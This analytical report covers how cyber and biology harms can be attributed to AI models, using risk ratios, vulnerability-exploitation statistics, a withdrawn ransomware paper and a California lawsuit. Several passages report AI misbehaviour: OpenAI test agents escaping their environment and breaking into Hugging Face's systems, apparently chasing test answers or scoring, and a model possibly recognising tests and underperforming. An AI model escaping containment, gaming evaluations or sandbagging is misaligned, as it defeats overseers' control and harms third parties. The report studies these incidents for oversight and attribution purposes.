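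Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio (2026), in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. A measurement taken at launch may therefore be out of date within weeks.

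None of these restrictions work on an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two such models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September, so with the same lag, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI measured only two models and the lag may be longer for difficult exploits. But it suggests that restricting access gives defenders months rather than years. They will benefit only if they fix flaws in that time, and maintainers are already struggling to keep up.

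### Who checks the developers

Developers write the thresholds, run many of the tests and announce the verdicts, and their commercial interests can bias those verdicts in either direction. Critics can reasonably suspect them of exaggerating, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. But a high rating can be expensive if it delays a release, so a developer that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to understate the danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

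Outside tests are the best answer to the suspicion that developers exaggerate their models' capabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI reported in December 2026 that the model had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI had not expected any model released that year to do this. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* notes that the model ran without the public version's cyber safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. The result strongly supports OpenAI's claim that the model is capable, but doesn't show that an ordinary customer could repeat the attack.

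In biology, the outside evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is less consistent. thezvi writes that OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while another tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio found no clear jump in capability. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, about three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%, but it did worse than its predecessor in molecular biology.

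thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. OpenAI did find that it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't prove it underperformed on purpose. If it did, outside testers could be misled just as OpenAI could.

Independent testers also rely on the developer for access. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later, four days before the public release. That was long enough to find and recheck the missing refusals, but far too short for a laboratory trial with novices.

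Outside testing hasn't made the companies' verdicts comparable either. Nobody has established which of Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's levels, if any, corresponds to OpenAI's Critical level. The closest thing to a common scale is AISI's set of attack simulations, which it runs on models from several developers, but so far only on networks that nobody is defending.

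## Attributing damage to the model or to its circumstances

A danger threshold is a forecast of what people could do with a model. After a real attack, investigators instead have to ask whether the harm would have happened without the model, on the same scale and at the same time.

Attribution should account for the scale and timing of attacks, because a model can change both even if the attacker would have struck anyway. If a gang would have robbed 5 companies by hand and robs 50 with a model, the model accounts for 45 of the robberies. If the gang would have robbed the same company a month later without the model, the company lost a month in which it might have installed a fix.

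To answer the question, investigators have to consider what else could explain the harm.

| Rival cause | Example | What an investigator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's skill | The two undergraduates in a group that used Claude were already studying computing | What the attackers could do before they had the model |
| Other tools | The 2025 espionage campaign relied mostly on free security software | Which steps the model added |
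| Unfixed systems | The flaws in PaperCut were public before the mass attacks began | Whether the victims had time to install a fix |
| Stolen credentials | One stolen token opened a company's cloud systems | Who stole it, and how |
| Weak oversight | OpenAI's agents spent days inside another company's systems in July 2026 | When somebody noticed, and what they did |
| Disabled safeguards | The same agents ran with reduced safeguards | Whether the public version would have refused |

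### The excess fraction

For a large number of attempts, the comparison is a simple calculation. In the invented example from the start of this report, 10 of 100 people succeed with a search engine alone, and 15 of 100 succeed when they also have a model. Ten of those 15 successes would have been expected without the model. The other five are a third of the 15, and this share is called the *excess fraction*.

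In the general formula, N is the number of people who try with the model, p₁ is their success rate, and p₀ is the success rate without it.

1. With the model, N × p₁ people succeed.
2. Without it, N × p₀ would have succeeded.
3. The excess fraction is (N × p₁ − N × p₀) ÷ (N × p₁) = 1 − p₀/p₁.
4. The risk ratio RR is p₁/p₀, so the fraction is 1 − 1/RR, or (RR − 1)/RR.

The laboratory trial of novices estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, which attributes 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or about 30%, of the successes among novices using a model to the model itself. The interval around the risk ratio ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models accounting for anywhere from none of those successes to about 62% of them (1.62 ÷ 2.62). At the lower end the calculated fraction is negative, because novices would have done better without the model, so there are no excess successes to explain.

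The *probability of causation* is the chance that the model made the difference for a particular person who succeeded. It can be much higher than 30%, because a model may help some people and mislead others who would have succeeded alone. The table shows two ways to get the same 15 successes with the model and 10 without it.

| Kind of person | If the model misleads nobody | If the model misleads four people |
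|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 10 | 6 |
| Succeeds only with the model | 5 | 9 |
| Succeeds only without the model | 0 | 4 |
| Fails either way | 85 | 81 |

If the model prevented no successes, it made the difference for 5 of the 15 people who succeeded with it, or 33%. If it prevented four, it made the difference for 9 of the 15, or 60%. The risk ratio is 1.5 in both cases. The excess fraction equals the probability of causation only if the model never prevents a success, and otherwise it is too low. In the laboratory trial, models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences, so they may well have prevented some successes. The risk ratio could even be 1 if a model helped five people succeed and caused five others to fail.

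The formula also doesn't account for timing. Someone who would have succeeded a week after the trial ended counts as a failure, and a success in the second week counts the same as one in the seventh.

The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, which is a more serious limitation when estimating real damage. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10% to 15% and also persuades twice as many people to try. Without the model, 100 attempts would have produced 10 successes. With it, 200 attempts produce 30. The model accounts for 20 of those 30, or 67%, but the formula gives 33%. In an extreme case, a fraudster uses a model to send 20,000 letters instead of 20, with the same success rate per letter. The excess fraction per letter is zero, but 99.9% of his victims are additional. A trial can't measure the increase in attempts because the organisers decide how many people attempt the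 task.

### Google's count of exploited flaws

No trial covers real computer attacks, so analysts compare the years before and after models became good at hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The study's counts of exploited flaws are much smaller. The n-day figures in the table are the total minus the zero-days.

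| Exploited flaws | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Rated high risk, total | 28 | 75 |

The monthly average rose by 67%. The total rose by only 11% because the later count covers eight months and the earlier one covers twelve. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the growth at almost 100%, which these counts do not support.

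The figures are consistent. Google found that attackers had exploited one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Multiplying 431 by the 141 exploited flaws gives about 60,800 disclosures in eight months. That is an average of 7,600 a month, which is plausible for a monthly count that starts at 5,045 and ends at 10,740.

Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to n-days. They account for about four of the seven additional flaws a month, or 57%, based on the averages in the table. But Google rounded the zero-day averages, so the n-day share could be as low as 43% (if the true zero-day figures were 7.5 and 11.5) or as high as 72% (if they were 8.5 and 10.5). A safer claim is that n-days grew much faster than zero-days, to about two and a half times their earlier rate.

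A single month also accounts for more than half of the increase in the zero-day average from 2025 to 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August. Without August, the 2026 average falls from 11 to about 9.4.

High-risk flaws account for the whole increase in exploited flaws. Those that Google rated high risk rose from 2.3 a month to 9.4, while all others stayed at 8.25. This agrees with Google's explanation in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) that the increase came from attackers quickly weaponising high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

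### Explanations other than AI

Google's claim about how AI contributed is cautious. It says "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to use models on fixes and published exploits than to search for new zero-days. The attacks that Google has documented make this believable, but they don't show how much of the increase came from models. Several other things could have raised the count:

- **More flaws to choose from.** ITPro reports that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google attributes this to a wider range of affected software makers and to the way some makers publish many flaws at once.
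- **Clusters of attacks.** If exploited flaws were independent events, chance alone would almost never produce a rise this large. But one group may exploit several flaws in a single campaign, and Google warns that such campaigns can sway the small monthly counts.
- **Better detection.** If more companies watch for attacks, they will record more of them even if attackers do nothing new.
- **New targets.** People disclosed more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software in 2026. Attackers had exploited only a handful, and in those cases AI was the target, whether or not it was also the tool.

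Some of these explanations still involve AI. If defenders publish the flaws they find with models, attackers have more flaws to exploit, even if the attackers never use a model themselves.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted by ITPro, instead concludes from the small rise in zero-days that models are probably not yet mature enough to discover important ones widely. This is hard to accept for the best models, given the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox. A simpler explanation is that most attackers had no access to those models, or had little need for zero-days while so many organisations left known flaws unfixed.

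### VulnCheck's different answer

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) casts doubt on whether attackers sped up at all. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to VulnCheck's figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). VulnCheck added 10% more exploited flaws to its list than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%.

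The two companies count differently. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, while Google recorded 141 in eight. VulnCheck includes old flaws if the evidence of attacks is new, and 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. It also draws on many sources, and a third of the flaws it lists are in website software, mostly WordPress add-ons. Google's period includes July and August, when disclosures peaked, so exploitation may have risen after VulnCheck's period ended.

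VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may have become faster, but the median can also fall when more new flaws are published, because recent flaws then make up a larger share of those exploited.

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4%. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so attackers could be somewhat less or more likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than others. The overall rate also includes attacks on old flaws, while most AI-discovered flaws are presumably recent. Leaving out the 148 old flaws lowers the overall rate to about 1.0%, which is still within the interval.

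The gap between VulnCheck's 1.3% and Google's overall rate of 0.23% comes from the two companies' counting rules, so comparing the two rates would wrongly make AI-discovered flaws look almost six times as likely to attract attackers.

### Discovery by defenders and use by attackers

The 1.3% figure measures how often attackers used flaws that other people had found with AI, not how often attackers used AI themselves. They could have exploited those 14 flaws by hand. A criminal who finds a flaw with a model has no reason to ask for credit, so the discovery would probably never appear among the 1,061.

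An AI agent from the security company Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and disclosing the flaw let customers protect themselves. According to Help Net Security, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more did so within seven. This doesn't show that the attackers used a model. Without the AI agent, the flaw might have stayed unknown for years, or an attacker might have found it first. The discovery probably protected customers who installed the fix quickly and exposed those who didn't.

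Google found that half of the flaws it identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI agents at important systems. Searching those systems would turn up more serious flaws whatever tool the researchers used.

VulnCheck goes too far in the other direction when it calls advanced AI capabilities overhyped. Its evidence includes the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic reported. Of these, 126 had become published vulnerability records, and attackers had exploited one. But Anthropic keeps most of its findings secret until maintainers can fix them. Successful secrecy would keep the rate of exploitation low, so the low rate is weak evidence of what attackers could do with the same model.

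### Signs that an attacker used a model

Before investigators can estimate a model's contribution, they have to establish that the attacker used one. The style of the code is often the first clue. Models tend to write neat programs with comments explaining each step, which a criminal working alone has little reason to add. However, some people also write this way, and a programmer can ask a model to tidy code she wrote herself.

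The strength of this evidence depends on how common model-written attack code already is. Suppose 90% of model-written attack programs have the tidy style, and so do 20% of those written by people:

- If models write half of 1,000 attack programs, 450 of the tidy ones come from models and 100 from people. A tidy program has an 82% chance of being a model's work.
- If models write only a tenth, 90 of the tidy ones come from models and 180 from people. The chance falls to 33%.

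An exploit's style is also better evidence of who wrote it than of who found the flaw. Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits* quotes Google describing the criminals' zero-day exploit from May 2026 as one "that we believe was developed with AI". The flaw was a logic error that either a model or a human expert could have found.

Invented details are stronger evidence that a model wrote the code. A model may cite a vulnerability number that doesn't exist or call a function that the software never had, and people seldom do either by accident. But the attacker may have copied the passage from code someone else had published. Invented details are also a reason to doubt that the program works, and a program that fails can't have caused the damage. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025 and linked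 much of the growth to AI-generated code, including code that did not work or was misleading.

An AI company's account logs are the most direct evidence because they contain the attacker's requests and the model's answers. But each company has logs only for its own models, and nobody but the attacker has logs for an open-weight model he runs on his own computer. Google does not believe that anyone used Gemini for the May exploit, so its conclusion presumably didn't come from its own logs. Logs can also point to the wrong person if the attacker stole a customer's access. They show what the attacker asked for, but not always whether he used the answer or could have managed without it.

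Investigators can also correctly identify a program's use of AI but mistake a research project for a crime. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* recounts how researchers at the security company ESET announced what they believed was the first AI-powered ransomware, a program that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. They had found a sample on VirusTotal, a service for analysing suspicious files. The program was a prototype from New York University. It did use AI, but it did not work outside the laboratory and had no victims.

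### The withdrawn ransomware paper

A much larger error began with *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the cybersecurity company Safe Security. The paper claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, based on linking 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups.

The paper labels eight criminal groups as AI users and counts all 2,272 of their attacks, without showing that the attacks involved AI. That total is exactly the sum of LockBit's 815 attacks, RansomHub's 548 and those of the other six groups.

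The total of 2,811 appears to count only the ten groups listed in a later table. The paper presents it as the number of ransomware attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024, but it exactly equals those ten groups' attacks in 2024 alone. If the total does leave out every other group, the 80.83% figure is eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups. The table also labels the other two, Play and Medusa, "AI-associated", so on the paper's own reasoning the share would be 100%.

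The claim spread widely before experts challenged it. In September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that AI had powered the attacks and that the figure came from comprehensive, real-world data. In October, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper behind the claim "absolutely ridiculous". *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) points out that the paper never defines "AI-enabled" and that the government advisories it cites do not mention AI. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs from 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

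MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Siegel said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was growing and that people should find a way to measure it. That aim is reasonable, but the paper had already presented a precise measurement. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* also describes a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board.

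The paper's failure does not show that ransomware groups avoided AI. Beaumont said in 2025 that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, but people who investigate a break-in mostly see what the attacker left on the victim's computers. An attacker who used a chatbot to write a message or understand a network may have left no trace of it. Gooding cites industry reports that named stolen credentials and software flaws as the main ways in. Those are enough to explain most break-ins, though a model could still have helped someone use a stolen password.

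### The Hugging Face breach

Nobody disputes that AI carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. Its investigators believe the agents were looking for the test's answers. METR, which investigated independently, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

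The attack could not have happened without a capable model, but that was not the only condition:

- OpenAI ran its main research model with reduced safeguards.
- The test environment, which should have been isolated, had a route to the outside.
- Hugging Face's systems contained flaws and exposed credentials.
- Nobody stopped the agents in time, and they were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

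If each of these conditions was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the breach. By that measure, the model accounts for 100% of the damage, and so does each of the other four conditions. The shares add up to 500%, so it makes no sense to ask whether the model was responsible for a fifth or a half. The shares can also add up to zero. If agents can get in through either of two flaws, fixing only one changes nothing, so each flaw taken alone seems to account for none of the damage.

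In an account published in August, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and announced better isolation, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring. These measures address the circumstances more than the model's abilities, which is sensible because a company can close a route out of a test environment much faster than it can make a capable model follow instructions reliably.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports his argument that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered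 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both could be right, since OpenAI may have contained this behaviour badly even if models from every lab are prone to it.

California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims concern the company's responsibility, and a court could decide them without working out how much of the damage the model caused. No court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK described the case in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

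Bonta called the breach one of 80 known incidents, which is his most quoted figure. These are cases in which OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. If that is correct, anyone counting incidents from public reports would have missed about two-thirds.

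The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September in which OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Recording only the detection would have left out the delay, which was the more important failure.

### Records that would make attribution possible

Some of the necessary information already exists, but different organisations hold it:

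| Who holds it | What they would need to record |
|---|---|
| Victims | How the attacker got in, when each step happened, and how long a fix had been available |
| AI companies | The attacker's requests, the model's answers, the version used, and which safeguards were active |
| Vulnerability databases | Who found each flaw, what part AI played, and when attackers first used it |
| Companies testing agents | Every escape or loss of control, including those that harmed nobody, and how long people took to respond |

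Public vulnerability records have no standard label for flaws found by AI. Help Net Security adds that cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without creating a public record. A label would help, but it would have to distinguish a model that found the flaw from one that only wrote the report.

Calculating a success rate also requires counting failed attacks. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers on the internet to see who attacks them, and observed attacks using 61 of the 495 flaws on its list. These computers record attempts that a real victim might never notice or report.

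Even complete records would describe only what happened with the model, so investigators also need a comparison. They could measure how quickly attackers exploit newly fixed flaws before and after a new model's release, both in programs with public source code and in programs with secret code. Suppose the median time falls from 20 days to 8 for public code and from 30 days to 25 for secret code. The difference between the two changes, 12 − 5 = 7 days, would be a rough estimate of the model's effect where it has source code to analyze. That estimate would be too low if the model also sped up attacks on secret code, and wrong if attackers had turned to public code for some other reason.

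When an AI company closes a criminal group's accounts, investigators of the group's break-ins could also check whether it attacks fewer organisations over the next few months. A lasting fall would suggest that the model had mattered. If the attacks continued at the same rate, the group may never have needed the model, or it may have switched to another one. The AI company usually can't tell which, because the group has left its service. It would therefore have to share the date of the ban and the group's technical traces with the investigators.
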